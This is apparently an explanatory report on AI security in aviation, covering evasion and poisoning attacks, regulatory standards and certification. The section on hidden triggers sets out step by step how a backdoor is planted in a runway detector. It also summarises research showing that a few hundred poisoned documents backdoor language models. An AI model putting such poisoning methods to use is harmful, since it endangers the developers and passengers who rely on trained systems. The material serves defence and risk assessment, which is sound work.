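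The attack in that study altered live readings, not training data, so it was evasion. But evasion can also lead to poisoning. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things* (2019) describes an aircraft that sends engine data from several flights at a time to the manufacturer, and an attacker who attaches a device to the aircraft's internal data network to falsify that data. If the manufacturer archives those readings and later retrains on them, the false inputs to the current model also become poisoned training data for the next one.

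### How a hidden trigger works

The altered pump records make the model worse for every pump, whereas a model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker has chosen in advance. A backdoor in a runway detector would develop as follows.

1. The attacker chooses a trigger that is rare in ordinary pictures, such as an unusual marking on the ground.
2. Some training pictures acquire the marking, together with a label that puts the runway slightly too far left.
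3. During training, the network reduces its errors by linking the marking to the shift, since nothing else in those pictures explains it.
4. The developer tests the network on pictures without the marking, and it passes.
5. In service, the network shifts the runway only when the marking is in view.

A trigger can be a much simpler shape than an evasion pattern because the network has learned to respond to it, whereas an evasion pattern has to exploit errors the network already makes. The attacker also chooses the direction of the error, but needs access to the training data as well as the scene.

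Testers are unlikely to find a trigger by guessing. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave poisoned models phrases that resembled the triggers without matching them, and the models mostly behaved normally.

### How few poisoned examples are enough?

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt models of every size they tested. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, a trigger and then gibberish, and the corrupted models produced gibberish when given the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents. Researchers used to measure poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controlled, which made models with huge training sets look safe, but the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent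 of the largest models' training text.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Making the model answer harmful requests when the trigger appeared took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

For simple models, one record can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this for an attacker who knows the training method and the general range of the data but none of the individual records. For a linear classifier, the poisoned record must have a size r of at least

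r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Here n is the number of genuine records, R is the size of the largest one, τ measures how closely the genuine records can line up with the poison, and C is a training setting. With 1,000 records and a τ of 0.1, r would have to be more than 100 times R. The attacks worked with far smaller records on standard test sets, but Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would detect them. For sensor data, a simple limit on plausible values might stop the cruder attacks.

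None of these experiments used aviation data. The fixed number is partly reassuring for a small dataset, because 250 pictures are 5 per cent of a set of 5,000, and a team could check all 5,000 by hand. But one employee of a labelling firm may handle several thousand pictures, and so could corrupt 250 of them alone. Nor is 250 a reliable safety limit for a runway detector, since it comes from language models of a quite different size and kind. The finding that adding more clean data is no dependable protection probably does apply to aviation.

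Adding clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small network on pictures of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified new patched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 only 9.8 per cent of the time. When they trained it again with 9,000 more pictures of 0 to 4, unpatched and correctly labelled, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

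Their explanation is that the patch always appeared with the digits 0 to 4 in the first training set, so the network could learn to associate the wrong label with the shapes of those digits instead of the patch. Adding the clean pictures left the patch as the only feature that predicted the wrong label. A manufacturer could therefore test one supplier's pictures alone, find no backdoor, and then create one by merging them with good pictures from another supplier. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and a manufacturer would expect that resemblance if two firms labelled runways to the same specification.

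Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. This is compatible with Clarke and colleagues' results, because Souly's team added the clean data after the model had learned the backdoor, while Clarke's team mixed it in from the start.

### Where the data comes from

Developers of general-purpose models gather much of their data from the public web, where anyone can publish. LAION-400M lists the web addresses of about 400 million pictures, with captions, so a person who buys a lapsed address can change the picture behind it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a finding that an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of the set, or some 40,000 pictures, for about $60. A developer would struggle to find out who had supplied those pictures.

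AI agents that search for data can also introduce corrupted data. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), researchers published a poisoned dataset and gave research questions to three AI systems. The systems retrieved the dataset in 84 per cent of runs and repeated its false conclusions without caveat in about half. When they avoided it, this was often because they had not found it rather than because they had recognised it as false. An engineer who asks such an agent to collect public flight data runs a similar risk.

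Aviation's closest equivalent to the open web is the crowd-sourced ADS-B archive. Ngamboé and colleagues trained their detectors for false messages on recordings from one such archive, run by the OpenSky Network. According to *OpenSky Report 2025* (2025), enthusiasts, academics and supporting institutions run most of the network's receivers. A contributor can send false data to an archive over the internet without transmitting anything by radio.

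Someone appears to have done this to another archive, ADS-B Exchange, on 28 January 2026. The site showed a fake Air Force One tracing a caricature of the US vice-president over Florida. Supercar Blondie's *A fake Air Force One seemed to appear over the United States* says someone probably injected the data through a ground receiver. Commenters in the discussion thread *Somebody used spoofed ADSB signals to raster the meme of JD Vance* pointed out that the aircraft did not appear on other tracking sites, which would have shown it if the radio signal had been real.

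A less obvious case has puzzled users of the same site since early 2025. L10H (2025), in *Bogus tracks GL7T D-AGLO 3C5D8F*, reported a business jet whose tracks copied the routes and climbs of airliners that had flown a few hours earlier, while some of its real flights were missing. On one flight, the copy's speeds were about 40 per cent too high. A post in *Bogus tracks GL7T D-AGLO 3C5D8F* (2026) noted that several receivers usually seemed to be following the false flights. Nobody in the thread established the cause, and it may be a software fault. The copied flights are more troublesome for a developer than the caricature, because they look like ordinary traffic and would pass a check that requires at least two receivers to agree.

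Archives have some defences against corrupted data. OpenSky filters out errors and possibly malicious changes, according to *Classi-Fly* (2019), which used OpenSky data to train a model to recognise types of aircraft. OpenSky also stores the time at which each receiver picked up a message. *A Localization Approach for Crowdsourced Air Traffic Communication Networks* (2016) uses those times to estimate where the transmitter was, and flags an aircraft if its claimed position is too far from the estimate for too long. The method correctly accepted 1,341 genuine flights, but the attacks in its tests were simulated, and a contributor who invents messages can also invent the times.

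Airline sensor records are much harder for a stranger to reach, and mechanics sign for their work, so an investigator can often trace an entry to a person. But a signature on a work order does not protect the copy that an analyst later exports to a spreadsheet. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) notes that industrial sensors tend to come from a few suppliers and share the same weaknesses. An attacker who can falsify one sensor's readings may be able to falsify those of hundreds with little extra effort, and can then make small changes to many records instead of large changes to a few.

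Developers use simulated runway pictures because no test aircraft can visit every airport in every kind of weather. Few outsiders can tamper with the generator, but one altered setting could put the same error into every picture. A test set from the same generator would contain that error too, so testing might miss it. Buying labels carries a similar risk if one firm labels both the training and test pictures. A manufacturer can reduce both risks by testing on real pictures that a separate team has labelled.

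### Collins Aerospace and dependence on one supplier

In September 2025, a ransomware attack hit MUSE, a system from the US company Collins Aerospace that lets several airlines share check-in desks, gates and baggage equipment. In a ransomware attack, the attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment for their release. The incident showed airports the risk of relying on a shared supplier, but it was not an attack on AI, and nothing published suggests that it altered a model or training data.

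RTX, Collins's parent company, reported in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that it learned of the incident on 19 September. MUSE runs on customers' own networks rather than RTX's, yet airports including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin had trouble at the same time. Staff went back to manual procedures. Pérez-Alonso's *Lessons From the European Airports Ransomware Attack* (2025) counts at least 217 cancelled flights. Collins was still restoring the software on 24 September, when British police announced an arrest, according to Insurance Journal's *Collins Aerospace Working on Restoring Software for Airlines Hit by Cyberattack* (2025).

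RTX did not expect the incident to have a material effect on its finances, although Pérez-Alonso estimates that the airports and airlines probably lost millions of euros. A supplier that bears so little of the loss may spend less on prevention than its customers would like, unless their contracts require more.

A poisoned model from a shared supplier would be harder to notice than the check-in screens, which failed visibly, so staff could switch to pen and paper within hours. A maintenance predictor with a shifted threshold would keep producing reasonable-looking answers for every airline that bought it, so no one would have a reason to switch to another method.

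Airports may soon have fewer suppliers. SITA, which already sells similar systems to airports, has agreed to buy the Collins business that makes MUSE and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (Comoglio, 2026, *SITA to Acquire Collins Aerospace Airport Solutions from RTX*).

### Provenance, signatures and poison detection

Data provenance is a record of where each item came from, who changed it and when. Developers can store each item with a hash, a short code calculated from the item's contents that changes if anyone alters them. If the airline in the pump example had stored hashes when it first closed the records, it could have detected the three edits. Provenance doesn't show whether a record was true to begin with, so a false reading from a hacked sensor would still have a valid hash. Provenance is most useful after a developer discovers a bad source, because the developer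 can then find everything that came from it and retrain without that data. For an aircraft, retraining also requires a new round of approval.

Signing software parts gives strong protection against tampering between the factory and the aircraft. The manufacturer calculates a hash of the finished file and signs it with a secret key. Before installing the file, the loading equipment checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects the file if even one bit has changed. Signing does not protect against poisoning during training, because the manufacturer would unknowingly sign the poisoned model. A thief who steals the key can also sign any file, much as the Binance attackers misused a deployment credential. And unless the loading equipment checks version numbers, it will accept an old version with a known flaw, because the signature is still valid.

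Poison detection searches for the bad records, and its history resembles that of prompt-injection filters. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) introduced TRIM, a defence for linear regression that they called highly resilient against all poisoning attacks. TRIM repeatedly trains the model, keeps the records that fit it best and discards the rest, so it assumes that poisoned records fit badly.

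Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed poison that fits well. Their simulated attacker chooses records to maximise

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

When α is 1, the attacker aims only for damage and produces extreme records. Lower values keep the poisoned records closer to genuine data. In one illustration, the defence TRIM removed several genuine records and none of the poisoned ones. In tests on loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, most defences made the model less accurate than no defence when the attack was stealthiest. The study's own method, BayesClean, accounts for the model's uncertainty about each prediction, and did better when stealthy poison was plentiful. The attacker in these tests knew all the training data. An outsider would rarely have all of an airline's engine records, though an employee might.

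Some defences start from a small set of records that the developer trusts. One identifies the training records that most increase the model's errors on the trusted set, and *SAGE* (2026) uses similarity to verified examples to clean the data. An aircraft manufacturer can build such a set more easily than a chatbot developer, because engineers can take a few hundred pumps apart and check which were worn. The trusted records will expose a shifted threshold if they include pumps near the boundary, but they are unlikely to expose a backdoor because none of them will contain the trigger.

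## Why does safety-critical operational data change the risk?

Operational data is the information that people and machines use to run flights safely, such as positions, clearances, weather, sensor readings and maintenance records. An error in this data can change where an aircraft goes. Safety engineers have a well-tested method for keeping dangerous failures rare, but it relies on the probabilities of random failures, whereas attackers cause failures deliberately.

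### Integrity and availability before secrecy

Security engineers protect three properties of data. ICAO's *Global Cyber Risk Considerations* (2025) defines confidentiality as keeping data from unauthorised people and systems, integrity as the accuracy and completeness of data, and availability as data being usable on demand by those with authorisation. Confidentiality is often the main concern for a chatbot that holds private conversations.

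The order of risk is usually different for data that steers an aircraft, with alteration the most serious, then loss, then disclosure. Suppose a controller clears a pilot to descend to 6,000 feet. Anyone with a suitable receiver can listen in, normally without causing harm. If the message never arrives, the pilot stays level and asks again, which causes a delay. If an attacker changes the altitude to 5,000 feet, the pilot may descend into the path of another aircraft and has no reason to question the instruction. EASA's July safety bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), likewise treats spoofing as riskier than jamming.

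Availability can matter as much at certain moments. A landing aid that goes blank just above the runway in fog could be as dangerous as one that gives wrong guidance, though the same failure at 3,000 feet is only a nuisance. Secrecy can also reduce availability. If aircraft encrypted their ADS-B messages, nearby aircraft without the right key could not read them.

Some aviation data needs to stay confidential. Many airlines run flight-data monitoring, in which analysts search recordings of ordinary flights for risky habits such as landing too fast. These recordings can show how a particular crew flew. Pilots and mechanics also voluntarily report their own mistakes, usually on the understanding that the airline will protect their identity. If an AI tool that searches these reports revealed who wrote them, people might stop reporting, and the airline would lose warnings of future accidents.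 The harm to safety would take months or years to appear.

Routes can also be sensitive, for example when an aircraft carries a head of state, prisoners or valuable cargo. Anyone may be able to track the aircraft once it broadcasts its position, so it is mostly the flight plan that needs to be kept secret. A traffic-flow model that receives flight plans days ahead could reveal them. Assessments of weaknesses are sensitive for a similar reason, and ICAO released only an extract of its guidance to the public.

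### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion target

For large aeroplanes, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classifies failures by the harm they could do and limits how often each may occur. The last column of the table applies this scheme to satellite positioning only as an illustration, because the actual class depends on the aircraft and the phase of flight.

| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Illustration |
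|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | The position disappears in cruise and the crew uses another aid |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | Several systems lose the position during a busy descent |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | A false position brings the aircraft close to high ground before the crew notices |
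| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | Nobody notices the false position in time |

A fifth class, for failures with no effect on safety, has no probability limit.

The one-in-a-billion target dates from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all catastrophic system failures together to occur less than once in 10 million hours. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total, or once in a billion hours.

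If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they fly 75 million hours in total. At the target probability of one in a billion per hour, a failure has about a 1 in 13 chance of happening even once in that time. A single successful attack that destroyed one of those aircraft would put the actual rate at about 13 times the target.

The FAA warns against relying only on a calculated failure probability of one in a billion. A manufacturer must also show that no single failure can be catastrophic, however unlikely, and the calculated probability is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

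### What happens to independence under attack

No single component is reliable enough to meet the catastrophic target, so manufacturers combine several. Suppose two channels each fail once in 100,000 flight hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has failed)

If the channels are independent, the failure of A does not affect B, so the probability that both fail is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 billion. This is ten times better than the target.

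If both channels use the same satellite position and a forged signal misleads them both, the second factor, the chance that B fails given that A has failed, rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1. The backup gives no protection against this attack, so the chance of losing both channels is the chance that the forged signal arrives and works.

A majority vote among navigation sensors can reject the correct position. If an aircraft compares two satellite receivers with one inertial unit, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements, two false satellite positions outvote the correct inertial one. Engineers can avoid this by counting both receivers as one source.

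If a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure, and it lists a sensor that feeds several systems as a possible common cause. Its definition of an external event includes lightning, birds and the condition of navigation services but excludes sabotage. An engineer could therefore complete the safety calculation correctly without considering that an attacker might forge the shared sensor data.

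Shared false inputs are common enough to measure. *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026) reports results from monitoring software on 886 Boeing long-haul aircraft. About 30 per cent of 305,510 flights had symptoms of satellite interference. Most of the affected flights lost the signal, but 19 per cent of affected flights, or about one in 18 of all flights, had position errors.

If those flights lasted seven hours on average, position errors occurred about 0.8 times per 100 flight hours. To meet the catastrophic target, the aircraft's other protections would have to stop all but one in 8 million of these errors from causing a catastrophe. That may be achievable, since most position errors happen high above the ground with a crew watching, but nobody has demonstrated such a figure for spoofing. Murphy notes that the systems that compare satellite data with other sensors are meant to catch signal failures,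 and that their effectiveness against spoofing is "unquantified".

A false satellite signal can also affect systems that seem unrelated. EASA lists terrain warnings, ADS-B, clocks, fuel calculations and text messages from controllers. Some crews have already received false terrain warnings telling them to pull up, and climbed steeply without coordinating with controllers. Such a climb may take the aircraft towards other traffic, and the aircraft's computers give the terrain warning priority over the traffic alert that should protect it. A safety analysis that examined the two systems separately could easily miss this combination.

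### When the attacker chooses the input

Developers usually state a model's reliability as an average. They run it on test inputs that resemble normal use and count the errors:

average error = sum of (how often each input occurs × 1 if the model gets it wrong, or 0 if not)

Suppose a developer correctly finds that a model is wrong on 1 input in 10,000 during ordinary flying. An attacker who finds one of those inputs and can present it to the model can cause the error every time they do so, which means the developer's error rate doesn't apply during an attack.

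Even without an attacker, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is far higher than one in a billion. A camera that takes 20 pictures a second produces 72,000 an hour, and the model would misread about seven of them. As the taxiing example showed, the aircraft can tolerate scattered errors, but not an attack that keeps feeding the model a bad input.

A manufacturer might add a second model to check the first. If each is wrong on 1 input in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 in 100 million. But two networks trained on the same images may fail on the same inputs. If the second is wrong on one in ten of the inputs that the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 1 in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as often. An attacker would search for these shared errors. Adversarial patterns often transfer poorly between networks, as the drone tests showed, so a second network should make the attack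 harder. The manufacturer still has to measure by how much. A radio altimeter or inertial unit is usually a better check than another network using the same camera, because a printed pattern cannot affect its readings.

### How aviation security rates likelihood

Nobody can measure the rate of attacks per flight hour the way engineers measure how often a pump fails, because attackers change their plans, and a technique unused for ten years may become common within weeks of somebody publishing the software for it. The *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Guide* (2023) from CANSO, the trade association of air traffic service providers, notes that in some industries threat assessment is replacing the traditional measure of probability.

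ICAO recommends rating the risk in stages. Assessors first describe an attack and who might carry it out. They rate its likelihood from that attacker's intent and capability, ignoring existing defences, and then rate the harm in a reasonable worst case. After that, they consider which weaknesses remain with the existing defences in place. If the safety and security specialists cannot agree on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, senior executives decide.

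EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), which applies to certifying aircraft and their equipment, assesses security risk by combining the severity of the harm with the difficulty of the attack, given the protection in place. The acceptable level of risk depends on the aircraft, so a threat with a major effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter.

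The following comparison shows how such a rating might work for two ways of misleading a landing system. The entries are illustrative.

| | Forging a radio signal near an airport | Altering the model before installation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's capability | Moderate skill and commercially available equipment | Access to the manufacturer's or airline's systems, and probably a signing key |
| Exposure | Any aircraft within range | A few computers and loading points |
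| Strength of protection | No proof of who sent the signal, but other instruments may disagree | Access controls, signatures and testing |
| Likelihood | Higher | Lower |
| Aircraft affected | Those that fly past | Every aircraft that installs the model |

Defending against the second attack may still deserve more money, because that attack could affect a whole fleet. A rating such as "lower" helps engineers decide what to protect first, but it is not a number, so they cannot use it in a one-in-a-billion probability calculation. Ratings also go out of date. US officials considered forged collision alerts unlikely outside a laboratory less than six weeks before false alerts reached aircraft near Washington. ICAO advises organisations to keep monitoring attackers' intentions and abilities and to repeat the assessment when these change.

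### No safe "off" state in flight

A company that discovers an attack on its chatbot can switch the chatbot off. Users complain, but the company gains time to investigate. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it lands, so once an attack is detected, the crew needs another way to do what the affected system was doing.

The time a crew has to respond depends on the phase of flight. In cruise, they may have many minutes to compare instruments and call a controller. An airliner 500 feet above the ground on a normal approach is about 42 seconds from touching down. It can abandon the landing and climb away, which is the closest it can get to an "off" state at that point, but it then needs fuel, a clear path and a reliable way to make the next approach.

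Shutting a system down can itself cause harm, as happened in the United Kingdom on 28 August 2023. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel appointed by the UK regulator, the CAA, traces the failure to one flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan followed all the rules, and nobody had tampered with it.

1. The software looked for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
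2. It then tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
3. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself to avoid passing false information to controllers.
4. The backup system took over, received the same plan, made the same mistake and disconnected itself too.

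Both systems had stopped about 20 seconds after the plan arrived. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 in a normal busy hour. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

The software gave up availability to protect integrity. That was reasonable for aircraft still on the ground, because traffic managers can hold them at their departure airports, but they could not hold those already flying towards the UK. The case also shows how a safeguard can help an attacker. If a monitor switches a model off whenever an input looks suspicious, someone who only wants to cause disruption can do so just by sending a suspicious input, without having to fool the model.

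### One flaw in every copy

The two UK systems failed together because they ran the same software on the same input, so the backup protected against a hardware failure but not a software error. The same problem can affect a whole fleet. Mechanical parts wear at different rates, so a worn valve on one aircraft is little evidence of wear on the others. But if 1,000 aircraft carry copies of one model, all the copies have the same errors from the first day, and an input that causes an error in one will cause it in the others under the same conditions.

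General-purpose AI has this problem on a larger scale, since millions of people may use one model. But the developer usually runs the model on its own servers and can replace it for everyone at once. An aircraft manufacturer has to correct the model, test it again, obtain approval and have mechanics install it on every aircraft. In the meantime, airlines must ground the aircraft, switch the function off or restrict when crews may use it. The last two options are acceptable only if the aircraft can fly safely without the model, so designers have to determine whether it can before the model enters service.

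Airlines could reduce the risk by using models from different developers, though this makes training and maintenance more expensive. Using different developers would help less if they bought their training data from the same supplier.

### Pilots and controllers as the fallback

The FAA lets manufacturers count on the crew to deal with some failures if the crew can respond without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks, but not as a substitute for sound design. It also considers quantifying crew errors infeasible at present. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that pilots will catch 99 per cent of a model's mistakes and count only the remaining 1 per cent in its calculation.

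The best evidence here on how pilots respond to attacks is *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019). In the study, 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 flew a simulator while false signals affected three conventional safety systems. One was the glideslope, a radio beam that shows whether an aircraft is descending towards the runway at the right angle.

| Simulated attack | Immediate response | Later response |
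|---|---|---|
| False terrain warning, at about 500 feet | 20 of 30 abandoned the first approach | 12 pilots switched the warning system off |
| False aircraft on the collision-avoidance system | Most followed four or five instructions before reducing the alerts | 15 ended with traffic warnings only, 11 with the system on standby and 4 with full alerts |
| False glideslope | 26 of 30 abandoned the first approach | 25 of those 26 would not trust the glideslope again |

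Most pilots chose the safe option, and the immediate effects were delays and extra fuel use. But repeated false alarms led many of them to switch off a system that might later have given a real warning. An attacker could similarly get pilots to switch off an AI assistant by making it annoying, even if no pilot ever believed a false output.

Pilots can also follow a system too readily. Three of the four who kept full collision alerts suspected the instructions were false but followed them anyway, because they thought reducing the alerts was too risky. That was defensible, since ignoring a real instruction could be fatal. The crews who climbed after false terrain warnings were also doing what their training requires. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which pilots noticed most attacks on navigation and flight management but missed some.

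The experiment probably made the pilots look better prepared than an ordinary crew. They knew the study was about cyberattacks, and good visibility let them check the runway by eye. Several said the false glideslope would be harder to recognise in bad weather or during an automatic landing. On the other hand, each flew a simplified simulator of a larger Airbus, with only limited help from the experimenter in place of a full co-pilot.

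None of these tests involved a learned model, so they do not measure over-reliance on AI. Pilots could find an AI error harder to detect if the model is usually right and gives no indication of uncertainty, because they get little practice at disagreeing with it. EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. During satellite interference, crews have no specific alert to distinguish jamming from spoofing. The RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, which summarises FAA guidance for pilots, lists fatigue, mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects of interference.

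Controllers have limited attention, and staff can replace an automated system only as fast as their equipment and training allow. On the day of the UK failure, the control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for entering flight plans by hand, because staff normally used them only to correct the few plans that the software rejected. Staff at the other centre, Prestwick, had no training in entering full plans. If AI lets a control centre handle more traffic with the same staff, the gap between the traffic and what staff can process by hand will grow unless the centre can also reduce traffic quickly.

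### The case that aviation is more forgiving

Aviation arguably tolerates a bad output better than many online systems do. The thieves who robbed Binance took only minutes to move money that the company could not simply take back. A false position on an airliner can cause an accident only if the other instruments, the crew and the controllers all fail to catch it, and the distance kept between aircraft is too small to absorb the error.

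Recent failures support this. The UK review found no reports of safety occurrences directly caused by the flight-planning failure, despite the enormous disruption. In Boeing's data, 92 per cent of flights with symptoms of satellite interference recovered before landing. EASA reports that interference is becoming more severe and more sophisticated, but has not judged it an unsafe condition that would justify mandatory action. Government oversight of aircraft security also looks sounder than the gaps in radio monitoring might suggest. A July 2026 GAO audit found that the FAA's processes for certifying aircraft and authorising ground systems aligned with all the key security practices GAO had identified.

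Much of this resilience comes from the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. The rule applies however unlikely the failure is, so it still works when an attacker causes the failure deliberately. This protection depends on engineers treating a shared signal, a shared training set or a copied model as a single point of failure, rather than counting each copy as a separate safeguard.

The evidence is also stronger for lost data than for believable false data. The UK software stopped visibly, and most of the affected flights in Boeing's data lost their satellite position instead of showing a false one. Large airliners also have more backups than small aircraft. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* describes the fatal crash of a King Air, a small twin-engined aircraft, on 14 May 2026. The aircraft was approaching Ruidoso, New Mexico, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area.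 Investigators have not established whether the jamming contributed.

Redundancy therefore needs checking against the particular attack. EASA advises airlines to check that their backups to satellite navigation work before flying into an area with known interference. If another system is already out of order, its substitute should not depend on satellites either. The same check would suit an AI landing aid, whose backup should not share its camera or model.

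## Which aviation security standards cover a system that contains AI?

Aviation has separate cybersecurity rules for products and organisations. Product rules cover the design of an aircraft and its equipment, and a manufacturer must show that the design meets them before the regulator approves it. Organisation rules cover how an airline, manufacturer or air traffic service protects the systems and information it uses. Both sets of rules apply to a learned model on an aircraft, because the manufacturer certifies the finished model as part of the aircraft, while other organisations may have supplied its data or may install its updates.

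Regulators wrote these rules with ordinary computers and networks in mind. The rules apply to a learned model as they do to any other software. Objectives specific to AI, such as those in the standard ED-324, apply in addition.

Two non-profit bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, jointly write the main technical standards and publish each one under two numbers, such as DO-326A and ED-202A.

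| Standard or rule | Scope | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-326A / ED-202A | Security process for certifying a design | Voluntary, but regulators on both sides accept it as proof | ED-202B replaced it in 2024, but EASA's guidance still cites the older edition |
| DO-356A / ED-203A | Methods for carrying out that process | Same | 2018 edition, with a change in draft |
| DO-355A / ED-204A | Security of aircraft in service | Same | EASA's guidance cites the 2014 edition |
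| CS 25.1319 | Large aeroplanes in Europe | Applies to new applications for approval | In force |
| FAA special conditions | One aircraft design each | Binding on that design | The FAA was still issuing them in June 2026 |
| FAA general rule | Large aeroplanes, engines and propellers | None until final | Proposed in August 2024, not final in July 2026 |
| Part-IS | Aviation organisations in the EU | EU law | Fully applicable since 22 February 2026 |
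| ED-205A | Air traffic ground systems | Voluntary unless a rule or contract adopts it | Published |
| FAA Security Authorization Handbook | The FAA's own systems | Internal FAA requirement | In use |
| US drone rule | Drones flying beyond their operator's sight | None until final | Proposed in August 2025 |

### How engineers assess a new design

DO-326A/ED-202A sets out what a manufacturer has to do about security, and DO-356A/ED-203A explains how to do it. EUROCAE's *ED-203A Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018) states that existing safety processes had not needed to address intentional disruption.

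Suppose a manufacturer wants to certify a hypothetical braking adviser that uses a learned model to estimate, before landing, whether the aircraft can stop on the runway. The model uses the aircraft's weight and speed and a radioed report on the runway surface. Mechanics load new versions from a laptop. Under AMC 20-42, the guidance in which EASA accepts these standards, the assessment would go roughly as follows.

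1. **Scope.** The engineers draw a boundary around the system and record what they assume about everything outside it. The model, its computer and the loading port are inside. The laptop belongs to the airline, so the manufacturer has to state what protection it expects the airline to provide.
2. **Assets.** They list what needs protection, including the model file, the runway report and the advice that the crew sees.
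3. **Threat conditions.** They work out what a deliberate attack could do to the aircraft and rate the harm on the same severity scale as for accidental failures. "The adviser wrongly shows that the aircraft can stop" might be hazardous, and "the adviser shows nothing" might be minor.
4. **Attack paths.** They trace each route to a threat condition. An attacker might put a tampered model file on the laptop or forge the runway report.
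5. **Difficulty.** They judge how hard each route would be, given the protection already in the design.
6. **Decision.** They combine the severity with the difficulty. If the risk is unacceptable, they add protection, check how well it works and repeat the decision until every remaining risk is acceptable.

The engineers might respond to the tampered file by adding a signature check to the loading port. The check's security assurance level (SAL) determines how rigorously they develop and test it. DO-356A defines levels from 0 to 3, and a measure that guards against a worse outcome generally needs a higher level.

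A SAL resembles the design assurance level (DAL) that aviation has long used for airborne software and hardware. DALs run from A, for items whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for items with no effect on safety. The braking adviser's software would have a DAL because it might fail by accident, and its signature check would also have a SAL because an attacker might try to bypass it. A high DAL does not make up for a missing security measure, since software developed to level A and working as designed would still calculate the wrong stopping distance from a forged runway report.

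A supplier can build a security measure into a separately approved piece of equipment and give it a SAL. The aircraft manufacturer can then take credit for that measure in its own assessment. This could suit a firm that sells one camera unit or AI computer to several manufacturers, but each manufacturer would still have to assess how the unit connects to the rest of its aircraft.

### What counts as passing

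Under AMC 20-42, a result is satisfactory if the system has no identifiable vulnerabilities, or if nobody can exploit the ones it has to cause an unacceptable effect. The first condition is unrealistic for most learned models, because researchers regularly find inputs that cause them to produce wrong outputs. A manufacturer would therefore have to argue the second, relying largely on protection outside the model, such as an independent sensor or a limit on what the model can command.

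Engineers verify the protection through analysis, inspections, reviews and tests of how the system handles hostile input. EASA calls for testing from an adversary's point of view only "when necessary". It should nearly always be considered necessary for a learned model, because passing a standard set of altered inputs is weak evidence that the model will withstand an attacker who adapts.

### Attacks that may fall outside the definition

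These standards protect aircraft against "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction". The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), which proposes a general US rule, defines this as human action that could affect an aircraft by accessing, using or changing its information or system interfaces without authorisation. The definition includes malware but excludes physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming.

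A tampered model file clearly falls within the definition. Forged satellite data probably does too, since the FAA lists digital data from GPS among the possible sources of vulnerability. A printed pattern beside a runway is much less clear, because nobody has gained access to the aircraft and the camera is working normally. A manufacturer could argue that the pattern is a physical attack and leave it to the safety assessment. But the FAA's safety guidance excludes sabotage from the external events that engineers consider. A manufacturer could therefore follow both sets of guidance and still leave an evasion attack like this out of both assessments.

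A regulator could also read the definition more broadly and treat the pattern as unauthorised use of an interface, in this case the camera. Manufacturers would be wise to include physical evasion in the security assessment under either reading, because security engineers are the ones who already have a method for thinking about attackers.

### Protection after the aircraft enters service

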